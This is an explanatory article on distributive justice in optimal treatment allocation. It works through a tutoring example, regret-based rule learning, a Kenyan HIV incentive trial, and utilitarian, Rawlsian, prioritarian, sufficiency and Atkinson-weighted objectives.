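# Distributive justice in optimal treatment allocation and in AI systems that allocate services

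## What does an optimal treatment rule maximise?

Treatment allocation is the problem of deciding who should receive a treatment or service when people respond to it differently, or when there is not enough for everyone. Statisticians and economists look for a good *treatment rule*, also called a policy, which assigns each person a treatment based on recorded characteristics such as age, diagnosis or past earnings. The treatment may be a drug, a prison sentence, a training course or a cash payment. More recently, organisations have begun to build such rules into AI systems that allocate services such as tutoring, care and legal help.

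Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy concerned with how benefits and burdens should be distributed among people. It applies to treatment rules because a rule that improves some people's outcomes and leaves others' unchanged affects how benefits are distributed. Statisticians mostly define the optimal rule as the one with the highest average outcome. Philosophers and welfare economists have developed alternatives that favour the worse off, limit inequality or require fairness between groups. Using one of these instead of the average can change who receives the treatment and the total benefit.

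### Potential outcomes and the value of a rule

Suppose a school has 100 students and 50 places in a programme where staff help students work with an AI tutor. The 60 students in group A would each score 70 on the final test without the programme and 80 with it. The other 40 students, group B, would each score 40 without it and 46 with it.

Each of these scores is a *potential outcome*, the outcome a person would have under a given treatment, whether or not they receive it. Y(1) is the outcome with treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, since if a student takes the tutoring, the score they would have had without it is never recorded. Researchers therefore work with the *conditional treatment effect*, usually written τ(X), which is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with the same recorded characteristics X. In the school, τ(X) is 10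 for group A and 6 for group B.

A rule d takes a person's characteristics and returns 1 (treat) or 0 (do not treat). Its *value*, E[Y(d)], is the average outcome the population would have if everyone's treatment followed the rule. Medical statisticians call such rules *dynamic treatment rules*, because the treatment adapts to the person. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes from Longitudinal Data* (Williams, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024) cites one for opioid addiction. It assigns injected naltrexone to homeless patients and buprenorphine-naloxone to patients with stable housing, because each group had a lower risk of relapse on that drug. The name also covers multi-stage rules, which revise the treatment at later visits and are harder to compute.

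Finding the rule with the highest value takes very little algebra. A person's outcome under the rule is Y(0), plus their gain if the rule treats them. Averaging over the population gives

E[Y(d)] = E[Y(0)] + E[d(X) · τ(X)]

E[Y(0)] is the average with nobody treated, and no rule can change it. The remaining term adds up the effects on the people the rule treats, with each type of person weighted by its share of the population. Treating a type raises this sum if its effect, τ(X), is positive and lowers it if τ(X) is negative, so the best rule treats every type with a positive effect and none with a negative effect. If τ(X) is zero, treatment makes no difference to the average, and *The Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule SuperLearner* (Montoya, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) withholds it by convention.

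Without tutoring the school's mean score is 58.0. Both groups gain, so with 100 places the school would tutor everyone and reach 66.4.

### What a budget does

The school has only 50 places, so it can no longer tutor everyone who would benefit. To maximise the total effect, it ranks students by conditional effect and tutors them in that order until the places run out. If it left out a student with a larger effect than one it tutored, swapping the two would raise the total. The cutoff therefore rises from zero to the effect of the student who takes the last place.

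In the school, the optimal rule gives all 50 places to group A, which raises the mean to 63.0. Group A has 60 members with identical effects, so the school has to choose by lottery which 10 miss out. A lottery over the whole school would on average tutor 30 students from group A and 20 from group B, for a mean of 62.2, so knowing who gains most raises the mean by 0.8 points.

When costs differ between people, the ranking uses effect per unit of cost. The 2022 paper *Targeting resources efficiently and justifiably by combining causal machine learning and theory* describes the procedure: sort by the ratio of benefit to cost and continue until the money is gone, or until a further unit of spending buys less than a unit of benefit. The order can flip. If a place for a group A student cost twice as much as one for a group B student, group A would gain 5 points per unit spent and group B would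 gain 6, and group B would come first. (With indivisible places the list can leave a little money over, and using it perfectly is the "knapsack problem" of computer science. Randomising the last place avoids the difficulty.)

Without a budget, the best treatment for one type of person does not depend on the situation of any other type. In *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, Charles Manski (2005) calls this problem separable and traces the property to three assumptions: the planner maximises mean welfare, no constraint links one person's treatment to another's, and each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. With a budget, the best treatment for one type does depend on the other types, but only through a single number, the cutoff. An objective is *decomposable* if nothing except a shared budget links the types in this way. Objectives that depend on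 people's relative positions generally do link them, as do spillovers, for instance if tutored students went on to help their classmates.

### Learning a rule from data

The school example takes the effects as given. In practice, researchers must estimate them, which requires three assumptions. First, the recorded outcome for a treated person must be their outcome under that treatment. Second, nothing unmeasured may influence both who received treatment and how they fared. Third, every type of person must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. A randomised trial ensures the last two by design, which is why so much of this work starts from trials.

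Much of the early work in biostatistics modelled treatment effects and derived the rule directly from them. As Montoya and colleagues summarise, James Robins (2004) modelled the effect of treatment against no treatment for each type of person, while Susan Murphy (2003) modelled the loss from giving a type of person one treatment when another would have been best. Other methods search among candidate rules for the one with the best estimated average outcome, without modelling effects.

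Economists asked a different question, which was how badly a rule learned from a finite sample could perform. They measure this by *regret*, the value of the best rule minus the value of the rule chosen from the data, averaged over the samples that might have been drawn. Suppose a misleading pilot study led the school to fill group B's places first and give the last ten to group A. The mean would be 61.4, which is 1.6 points lower than under the best rule. If pilots of that size lead to this choice one time in four, and to the best rule otherwise, the regret is 0.4 points. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, proposed judging methods by their worst-case regret over every pattern of treatment response the planner cannot rule out.

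Manski studied a simple method: divide people into groups by their characteristics, and give each group whichever treatment had the better average outcome in the trial. The hard part is choosing how finely to divide people. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026), a review of this literature, distinguishes the approximation error that comes from grouping together people who need different treatments from the estimation error that comes from making groups so small that comparisons within them are noisy. Jörg Stoye examined an extreme case in 2009. He considered a characteristic that varies continuously, such as income, so that no trial participant exactly matches anyone outside the trial, and he did not assume that people with similar incomes respond similarly. When the outcomes of both treatments are unknown, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret in this case ignores the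 trial data and assigns everyone's treatment by coin toss.

Nobody wants that rule, and the way out is to limit the rules under consideration before looking at the data. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, published in its final form in 2018, choose the rule with the highest estimated average outcome within a fixed class, and measure regret against the best rule in that class. For a trial in which the chance of treatment is known, they prove that worst-case regret is at most

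C · (M/κ) · √(v/n)

where C is a constant, M is the range of the outcome, κ is a lower limit on every participant's chance of receiving each treatment, n is the sample size and v measures the complexity of the class. More precisely, v is the largest number of people whom rules in the class can sort into treated and untreated in every possible way. For straight-line cutoffs on two characteristics it is 3. Quadrupling the sample halves the bound, and Kitagawa and Tetenov also show that no method can improve on that rate without further assumptions. The price is that the best rule in a simple class may fall short of the best rule overall, and regret so defined does not count the shortfall.

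Besides the statistical reasons for restricting the class of rules, laws forbid some rules, and caseworkers have to be able to apply the rest. Kitagawa and Tetenov use data on 11,204 adults from a randomised study of a US job-training programme to choose who should be eligible, based only on education and previous earnings. They leave out race, gender and age, which policy makers usually cannot use. After subtracting an average cost of $774 per person assigned to the programme, making everyone eligible brings an estimated net gain of $385 per head over 30 months. The best rule with one threshold for education and one for earnings makes 83% of people eligible and brings an estimated $687. A far more flexible rule makes 69% eligible and brings an estimated $1,257, but it divides people in an irregular pattern that would be hard to defend to an applicant. The intervals around the simpler estimates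 are wide (−$259 to $1,028 for universal eligibility and −$71 to $1,445 for the two-threshold rule), so the case for targeting in this programme is suggestive at best.

### A capped rule in Kenyan HIV care

Montoya, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule*, applied the cutoff rule to a real budget problem. Many people with HIV drop out of care. In a trial in the Nyanza region of Kenya, researchers randomly assigned 1,189 adults starting antiretroviral treatment to receive either 400 Kenyan shillings for each on-time clinic visit or the standard education and counselling. Success meant staying in care for a year and having a suppressed virus at the end. The payments raised the success rate by 9.9 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 15.2).

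The study then estimated who gained most, using an algorithm that kept three of more than twenty characteristics: whether a person walked more than five kilometres to the clinic, was self-employed, or worked for wages. These split the participants into eight types, with estimated effects between 7 and 25 points. Because every estimated effect is positive, the best rule with no cap pays everyone. With a cap, it pays those with the largest effects and draws lots among people tied at the cutoff. A 10% cap would allow about 119 payments. On these estimates, the 87 people who walked more than five kilometres would come first, and the other 32 payments would go by lot among the 373 people in the next type, self-employed people who lived closer and did no wage work. Maximising the mean therefore does not inherently favour people who are better off.

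The estimated success rate was 66.6% with nobody paid and 77.2% with everybody paid. Paying the top 10% raised success by 1.6 percentage points over paying nobody (interval 0.3 to 3.0), and each further 10% added roughly one point. The nearly steady gain is a problem for the method, because early payments would raise success much more than later ones if choosing the right people mattered a great deal. With half the participants paid, the targeted rule gained an estimated 5.3 points, and assigning the same number of payments by lottery would be expected to gain about 5.0. Montoya and colleagues tested the difference across all caps on the share paid and could not show that their rule beat random allocation.

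The cost of each additional success seems to point the other way, since it was lowest under the 10% cap and nearly three times as high when everyone was paid. But the study describes cross-validation, which guards against fitting noise, for the success rates but not for the cost ratios, so the success rates are safer to rely on. The payments work, but it is unclear whether anyone can predict for whom they work best.

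### What is utilitarian about it

Montoya and colleagues describe their results as "utilitarian-based" because the rule maximises only the expected outcome. This label is standard, and Kitagawa and Tetenov use it for the sum of individual outcomes. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, traces planning by the population mean to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. The label covers three separate commitments.

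The mean objective depends only on outcomes. It ranks two allocations equally if they lead to the same scores, even if one of them breaks a promise to a student or passes over someone who has waited since last year.

The objective adds up those outcomes, so a ten-point gain for one student offsets a ten-point loss for another, and a point counts the same for a student on 40 as for a student on 70. This is why E[Y(0)] is a separate term in the formula above and doesn't affect the choice of whom to treat. If group B's starting score were twenty points higher or lower but the gains were still 10 and 6, the 50 places would still go to group A.

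Ranking patients by need can also differ from ranking them by treatment effect. The 2024 study *A Machine Learning Method for Allocating Scarce COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibodies* describes a rule that ranked patients by how much the antibodies would reduce their risk of hospitalisation, and not by the risk itself. A weakened immune system was among the five characteristics that most influenced allocation in usual care, but it mattered relatively little in the learned rule. This is consistent with earlier findings from the same health system that these patients benefited minimally from the antibodies.

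Finally, the mean does not depend on whose outcomes they are, so it does not change if any two students exchange scores. Group membership matters only as a predictor of gain. If group B had gained 10 points and group A 6, group B would have filled its 40 places first. Many rivals of the mean objective are impartial in the same way, including several that favour the worse off. The long-standing objections to averaging are mostly objections to adding up different people's outcomes.

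Maximising the mean outcome is utilitarian only if the measured outcome is well-being. Test scores, suppressed viruses and dollars are at best proxies for it. Manski's framework has a separate welfare function that converts the outcome into whatever the planner ultimately cares about, net of costs if necessary. An analyst who averages the raw outcome in effect assumes that every unit of it does the same amount of good. This is hard to believe of money, since an extra $1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one, so a utilitarian would have reason to reject a rule that maximises average earnings. The same can hold for test scores. If a point gained at 40 does more than five-thirds as much good as a point gained at 70, then six points for a group B student do more good than ten for a group A student. A utilitarian would then give group B its 40 places first, and accept a mean score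 of 61.4 instead of 63.0.

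## Why might the best average be unjust?

The rule that maximises the school's mean score leaves all 40 students in group B without a place. One objection is that an extra point may do more good for a student who scores 40 than for one who scores 70. That objection fails if scores measure well-being exactly, because a point is the same benefit whoever receives it. A utilitarian would then have no complaint about the rule, but many philosophers would still object, though they disagree about why.

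### The case for adding up

For a long time utilitarians had little to say about why anyone should add up different people's well-being. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare argued for utilitarianism but took this part of it for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived the sum from premises about risky prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version there are three:

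1. What is good for each person follows expected utility theory. Each outcome has a number for that person, its utility, and a prospect is better for them if the probability-weighted average of these numbers is higher.
2. The moral ranking of prospects follows the same theory, with its own numbers.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is the *ex-ante Pareto* principle ("ex ante" because it compares prospects before anyone knows the outcome).

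Two students and a coin are enough to see how the sum comes out of this. Let W(a, b) be the moral value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Ben's is b. Choose the scales so that a student without tutoring has utility 0, and W(0, 0) = 0. In the first coin toss, heads means that both students get tutoring and tails that neither does. In the second, heads means that only Ann gets it and tails that only Ben does. Either way, Ann has a one-half chance of tutoring, and so has Ben. The two tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the third premise equally good morally. By the second premise, the moral value of a toss is the average of the values of its two results, so

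½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

and hence W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). With Ben's outcome fixed, the moral ranking has to agree with Ann's own, which makes W(a, 0) a constant multiple of a. The same goes for Ben. Moral value is therefore a weighted sum of the two utilities. If it also makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being, the weights are equal.

Harsanyi (1975) restates his second argument in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. He argues that people make a moral judgement when they choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. A rational person choosing this way would pick the arrangement with the highest average utility. Someone with a 1-in-100 chance of being each student in the school can expect to gain 5.0 points if group A gets all the places and 3.4 if group B comes first, and so would choose the mean-maximising rule.

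The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) describe his criticism as a charge that the theorem is hardly relevant to social ethics. Sen argued that the utilities in the theorem measure how good prospects are and may not be amounts of well-being. Perhaps a guaranteed 50 units of well-being is better for a person than an even chance of 0 or 100. If so, each extra unit of well-being adds less utility, and a sum of utilities favours the worse off. To derive utilitarianism from the theorem, one must also assume that an even-odds, double-or-nothing gamble with a person's well-being is exactly as good for them as keeping what they have, which is hard to believe at first sight.

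Harsanyi maintained that utilities measure how much things matter to people. He argued that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about the $1,000 as about the $5. But that person might simply enjoy gambling, so the example doesn't settle the matter. Sen's objection doesn't refute the additive form, so anyone who wants an objective that depends on how people compare with one another must still reject one of the three premises.

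### Separate persons

In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) objects to adding up different people's gains and losses: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Adding up seems natural because a person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society by imagining a sympathetic spectator who experiences everyone's gains and losses as his own. But the student who goes without tutoring and the student who gains from it are different people, so the gain does not compensate the student who loses.

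Rawls connected this with Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi found the connection forced. He argued that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to is not using them, and that if it were, giving a place to the student who gains less would "use" the student who gains more. He seems right about scarce places, since someone goes without no matter who gets the last one. The separateness of persons is a reason to doubt that a larger gain to someone else makes up for a student's loss, but it does not determine who should get the place. The philosopher Gibson, writing on Rawls and health care, likewise holds that getting from the separateness of persons to Rawls's own principle takes further commitments.

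Rawls combined those commitments in a thought experiment, the *original position*. People choose the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or idea of a good life. Harsanyi's equal-chance model is similar, but Rawls denied that people in the original position should assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He argued that they would have no evidence for those probabilities and would be gambling with their own and their descendants' basic standard of living. Rawls thought they would choose by *maximin*, comparing options by their worst possible result. They would then adopt the *difference principle*, under which inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

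In later work Rawls relied more on reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that this argument starts from an equal division of income and wealth. People with less can accept others' advantages if these also improve their own prospects. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

### How much can the worst off demand?

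Maximin means choosing the treatment rule under which the worst-off person or group does best. The school would first give group B its 40 places. Maximin alone would not determine what to do with the other ten, because group B would still be worst off at 46. Rawls's more exact version breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on, so the ten places would go to group A.

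Harsanyi first criticized maximin as a rule for making decisions. Someone might have to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one that requires a flight. Because the flight might crash, maximin requires taking the dull job, however small the risk. A person who follows the rule therefore behaves as if the worst case were certain. Harsanyi argued that refusing to assign probabilities does not avoid this problem, because the choice implies them anyway.

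As a principle of justice, maximin gives the worst off absolute priority, however little they gain and however much others lose. Harsanyi described a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient would get the dose, but Harsanyi thought it obvious that the otherwise healthy patient should have it. In the school example, if tutoring raised each group B student's score by a tenth of a point, maximin would still give them the first 40 places. Together they would gain 4 points, while group A would miss out on 400.

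Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" and asked how many people must be involved before different moral principles apply. A country's health service faces the same kind of choice as the doctor when it decides whether its scarce staff should first treat the patients who would benefit most or the sickest, and its decision may affect hundreds of thousands of people.

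Harsanyi's question is a good one if Rawls's restriction is about size, but it mainly concerns kinds of institution. Rawls applied the difference principle to the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements, and warned that it might not suit private associations or smaller groups. Gibson doubts that health-care institutions clearly belong to the basic structure, and notes that Rawls rejected judging single transactions in isolation. On this reading, the antibiotic case does not refute Rawls's theory, but the designer of a treatment rule cannot justify maximin just by citing Rawls and has to answer Harsanyi's examples directly.

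In *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, Hooker and Williams (2011) maximise the position of the worst off (maximin) while the gap between people is small, and move towards maximising total utility once the gap passes a set size. They reason that a very wide gap may mean the worse-off person is hard to help, so closing it would take too much from others. They cite some evidence, part of it indirect, that the public thinks about health in roughly this way.

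### Priority, equality and having enough

It is possible to favour the worse off without giving them absolute priority. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority*, starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's. A family with one healthy child and one with a painful disability could move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, though other considerations might outweigh this. Parfit saw two quite different ways to explain such a judgement.

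One answer comes from *egalitarianism*, which Parfit divides into two kinds. "Telic" egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Most of them also care about how well off people are, and weigh the two concerns against each other. "Deontic" egalitarians object to inequality only where it involves injustice, for instance if an official gives unequal shares to people with equal claims. They see nothing unjust in an inequality that nobody can change.

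The other is *prioritarianism*, which Parfit called the Priority View. It holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. A prioritarian looks at each person's own level, regardless of whether anyone else is above or below it. Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* illustrates the contrast with two populations. In one, half the people are at level 2,000 and half at 1,000. In the other, the levels are 20 and 10. Everyone in the first population is better off than anyone in the second, which is what a prioritarian cares about, but the gap between the two halves is a hundred times as wide.

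The two views differ most sharply on levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose the school has given group B its 40 places and is deciding about the other ten. If it leaves them empty, the groups' average scores are 70 and 46, a gap of 24 points. If it gives them to group A, the gap grows to 25.7. A telic egalitarian has to accept that leaving the places empty would be better in one respect, while a prioritarian sees nothing good about it. In Temkin's harsher example, half the people in a world are blind. Blinding everyone else would produce equality, but many people find it abominable to suggest that this would improve anything.

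Most telic egalitarians would fill the ten places, since they also care about how people fare. That does not fully answer the objection because, as Parfit (2012) argued, a moral theory can reach the right verdict overall and still be wrong about which facts count in favour of an option. Temkin replies that the objection depends on a principle he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. Parfit's non-identity problem casts doubt on this principle. A reckless policy today may change who is born later, so that the people who suffer from it would not otherwise have existed. It is then hard to say that the policy is worse for them, but it still seems to make things worse.

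Temkin discusses Ingmar Persson's suggestion that prioritarianism also conflicts with the spirit of the Slogan. If a prioritarian prefers six points for a group B student to ten for a group A student, the extra moral weight of the six points is not an extra benefit to anyone. This is a fair reply to a prioritarian who relies on the Slogan, but it does not make levelling down attractive. Someone who finds the ten empty places pointless can reject telic egalitarianism without accepting the Slogan in general.

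In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) objects that prioritarianism can favour small benefits to people who are already well off over substantial benefits to people who are better off still. *Sufficiency* views avoid this by setting a threshold. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that inequality among people who have enough is no cause for concern. The allocation then depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose the school maximises the number of students who pass. If the pass mark is 45, it gives group B all the places that group can use. If the pass mark is 75, only group A students can reach it, so the school follows the same rule as it would to maximise the mean.

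### Fair chances

None of these views, applied to final scores alone, accounts for how the school chooses between identical students. When group A fills all 50 places, ten of its 60 identical students have to miss out. Drawing lots seems fairer than going down the alphabet, even though both give the same distribution of scores.

The economist Peter Diamond used this idea to argue against Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose there is one place left, and Ann and Ben have equal scores, equal gains and equal claims to it. Giving the place to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two equally good results is no better than either of them. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a chance. If he was right, the moral ranking does not follow expected utility theory, and Harsanyi's second premise is false. Diamond rejected the theory's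 *independence* axiom, under which mixing the same third prospect into two others never changes which of them is better.

A defender of Harsanyi can point out that once the coin has landed on Ann's side, the school faces the same choice between Ann and Ben as before. If tossing the coin was better than simply giving Ann the place, why not toss it again? The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance. But then the value of an outcome depends partly on how it came about, which a list of final scores does not include.

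Unequal claims are harder. The philosopher John Broome held that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A single place cannot be shared out in proportion, but chances can. Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, works this out for two people, taking the strength of a claim to be the size of the benefit. If the last place would bring a group A student 10 points and a group B student 6, their chances should be 10/16 and 6/16. The expected gain is 8.5 points, compared with 10 if the place simply goes to the group A student. (Broome did not mean "proportion" so exactly. What he insisted on is that equal claims get equal satisfaction, stronger claims more, and weaker claims at least some.)

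Benefit is only one possible measure of a claim's strength. If the school instead uses need, measured by how far a student falls short of 100, the group B student's claim is 60 and the other student's is 30. The group B student's chance then rises to two-thirds, and the expected gain falls to 7.3.

Lotteries of this kind are hardest to defend when lives are at stake. Segal considers one dose of a medicine that would save one patient with probability ½ and another with probability ¼. A lottery in proportion to these claims gives the patients chances of 2/3 and 1/3 of getting the dose. The chance that somebody survives is then about 42%, compared with 50% if the first patient gets the dose for certain. Broome accepted that fairness can give way to other considerations. Frances Kamm suggested that a rescuer who can save either five people or one should hold a lottery with chances of 5/6 and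 1/6, but Segal reports that Broome would save the five for certain.

### Can the winners compensate the losers?

Economists' standard answer to complaints about distribution is to make the total as large as possible and then compensate whoever lost out. This can work when the gains are in money. Suppose one place on a training course would raise Ann's earnings by $10,000 or Ben's by $6,000. If Ann takes the place and pays Ben $7,000, she gains $3,000 and he gains $7,000, so both do better than if Ben had taken it.

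But Ann has to actually make the payment. If she keeps the $10,000, Ben gains nothing from the fact that she could have paid him. An agency that designs a training programme usually has no power to tax the people who benefit from it, so the answer depends on some other institution doing so.

Health and schooling raise a deeper difficulty because people cannot transfer these outcomes to one another. Group A's students cannot give their extra points to group B, and in Harsanyi's antibiotic case, the patient who recovers cannot give the other a share of the recovery. (Harsanyi himself used the case to argue for maximizing the total.) Money might buy group B a different kind of teaching, if the school has a second budget and the teaching works, but it cannot compensate a patient who has died. For outcomes like these, the allocation largely settles the distribution, so the designer cannot leave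 fairness for someone else to address later.

### What a formula has to settle

Choosing between these views is not enough to produce a formula. Card and Smith (2020) observe in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* that any function that turns many people's welfare into one number will give some very different distributions the same value. Adding up welfare, for example, treats an equal and an unequal population alike if their totals match. The designer has to make three choices to decide which differences the number should reflect.

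The first is what to distribute: treatments, gains, final outcomes or chances. The table compares three ways of filling the school's 50 places.

| | Group A first | Group B first | Lottery over the whole school (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share tutored, A / B | 83% / 0% | 17% / 100% | 50% / 50% |
| Average gain, A / B | 8.3 / 0 | 1.7 / 6.0 | 5.0 / 3.0 |
| Average final score, A / B | 78.3 / 40.0 | 71.7 / 46.0 | 75.0 / 43.0 |
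| School mean | 63.0 | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The lottery gives everyone the same chance of a place, but group A gains more from it, so the gap in final scores grows from 30 points to 32. Putting group B first narrows that gap the most, but the two groups then receive tutoring at very different rates. Which rule counts as equal depends on what we choose to equalise, such as the chance of a place or the final scores.

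The designer also has to decide among whom the distribution should be fair. Most of the philosophers above have individuals in mind, whereas rules for public services often compare groups, because the data are about groups. A group A student who scores 30 is worse off than anyone in group B, but a rule that ranks groups by their averages would put that student behind all of group B. The designer must also decide how large a population to consider. Parfit asked whether equality should hold within one community or among everyone who ever lives, and a school that looks only at its own 100 students has chosen a very small community.

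The third choice is whether to judge the distribution before or after luck has had its effect. The two coin tosses in Harsanyi's proof give Ann and Ben the same prospects, but the first always gives them the same outcome and the second always gives them different ones. Someone who cares about how people end up can prefer the first toss, and so reject the ex-ante Pareto principle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that several philosophers accept the principle when outcomes are certain but deny it when they are risky.

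These choices can change what the school should do even if everyone agrees on maximin. Suppose the school had only 30 places, so that at least ten group B students would stay at 40 whatever it did. If maximin applies to individuals' final scores, every allocation is equally good, including one that gives all 30 places to group A. If it applies to group averages, or to each student's expected score before the draw, the school should hold a lottery among group B's students, which raises the group's average and each member's expected score from 40 to 44.5.

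## Can the outcome be reweighted in favour of the worse off?

The simplest way to build priority for the worse off into a treatment rule is to transform the outcome before averaging it. The school would convert each student's score y into a value u(y), using a function u that always rises, but more slowly at higher scores (a *concave* function). A one-point gain from 40 then adds more value than a one-point gain from 70. The school would choose the rule with the highest average value, E[u(Y)], instead of the highest average score.

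The rest of the problem stays almost the same. The value of a rule d is now

E[u(Y(d))] = E[u(Y(0))] + E[d(X) · τᵤ(X)]

where τᵤ(X) is the average of u(Y(1)) − u(Y(0)) among people with characteristics X. The school can apply the same rule as before with τᵤ in place of τ, so the objective is decomposable. As Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*, point out, the method for learning a mean-maximising rule also carries over: the analyst transforms each recorded outcome and runs the same procedure.

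This follows from the independence axiom, which Diamond rejected in his argument for lotteries. Under the axiom, whatever two options have in common cannot affect how they compare. When the school compares two plans for group B, group A's scores are the same under both, so they cannot affect the comparison.

Without a budget, the transformation u often doesn't change who should be treated. If treatment makes everyone of a type better off, treating them raises the average of any increasing u. The choice of u can matter if treatment helps some people of a type and harms others. Suppose it moved half of them from 50 to 75 and the other half from 50 to 30. The mean would rise by 2.5 points, but the average logarithm would fall. In the school example, everyone gains from tutoring, so u matters only because places are scarce.

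### The Atkinson family

The usual choice of u comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson (1970):

u(y) = y^(1−θ) / (1−θ) if θ ≥ 0 and θ ≠ 1, and u(y) = log y if θ = 1

The parameter θ measures aversion to inequality. The objective is the mean when θ = 0 and approaches maximin as θ goes to infinity. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) gives the trade-off for values in between. For small changes, a gain of one unit for a person at level yᵢ offsets a loss of (yⱼ/yᵢ)^θ units for a person at a higher level yⱼ. For example, a one-point gain for a student scoring 40 offsets a loss of 1.75^θ points for a student scoring 70.

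| θ | Value of a place in group B, relative to one in group A | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | A |
| 0.92 | 1.00 | about equal |
| 1 | 1.05 | B |
| 2 | 1.83 | B |
| 3 | 3.19 | B |

The places switch to group B at a θ of about 0.92. With the logarithm, tutoring is worth log(46/40) = 0.140 for a group B student and log(80/70) = 0.134 for a group A student. The school then tutors all of group B and ten students from group A, and the mean score is 61.4. Raising θ further has no effect because every group B student already has a place. The switch is abrupt only because the students within each group are identical. In a more varied population, the places would shift gradually as θ rose.

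Chen and Hooker object that θ has no apparent meaning apart from its role in the formula, which makes it hard to choose. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (Zambrano, 2025) offers a partial answer. If two workers earn the same wage w and a policy cuts one wage and raises the other, then at θ = 2 no raise, however large, can make up for a cut of more than half. This is because u(y) is then −1/y, which never rises above zero. The two workers start with a total of −2/w, and a worker whose wage falls to half of w contributes −2/w alone. At θ = 1 or below, u has no upper limit, so a large enough gain to one worker can outweigh almost any loss to the other. A planner who finds that unacceptable needs a θ above 1.

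Zambrano also expresses the objective in the units of the outcome. The *egalitarian equivalent* of a distribution is the level that, if everyone had it, the planner would judge as good as the actual distribution. At θ = 1, the egalitarian equivalent is a student score of 60.0 for putting group B first and 59.8 for putting group A first, so the planner only slightly prefers putting group B first. At θ = 2, the scores are 58.5 and 56.6.

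### Two reasons for the same curve

A utilitarian and a prioritarian can both use this formula. For the utilitarian, u converts an outcome such as money into well-being, and θ is a fact about people that research could in principle establish. For the prioritarian, Y may already be well-being and u adds the priority for the worse off, so measuring how people respond to money could not establish θ.

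Someone who accepts both reasons has to apply two curves, one after the other. If both are Atkinson curves with parameters a and b below 1, the result is another Atkinson curve whose parameter θ satisfies 1 − θ = (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, if a and b are both 0.5, θ is 0.75. A planner who takes θ from a survey therefore needs to know whether the respondents' answers already reflected priority for the worse off. If they did, adding that priority again would count it twice.

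The choice of scale also matters with the logarithm. Adding 100 to every score would not change the allocation at a school that maximises the mean, but with the logarithm it would move the places back to group A, because log(180/170) is 0.057 and log(146/140) is 0.042. Multiplying all scores by a constant does not change the allocation, but the zero point has to be meaningful. Zero is meaningful for income, but on a test it usually reflects only how the examiners set the questions.

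Chen and Hooker raise a related problem with the logarithm. One defence of it comes from bargaining theory, which measures each person's gain relative to what they would have if bargaining failed, so an unfair starting point can produce an unfair result. If the school measured gains from each student's untutored score, group B's 30-point disadvantage at the start would no longer count in the formula.

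### Counting people who have enough

Sufficiency objectives are additive too. To count the people who reach a level z, let u(y) be 1 if y is at least z and 0 otherwise. To measure how far people fall short of z, let u(y) be y − z if y is below z and 0 otherwise.

An allocation based on this count is sensitive to the pass mark. In the earlier example, a pass mark of 45 favours group B and one of 75 favours group A. At 50, group A already passes and group B cannot pass even with tutoring, so tutoring does not change the count and the school has no reason under this objective to tutor anyone.

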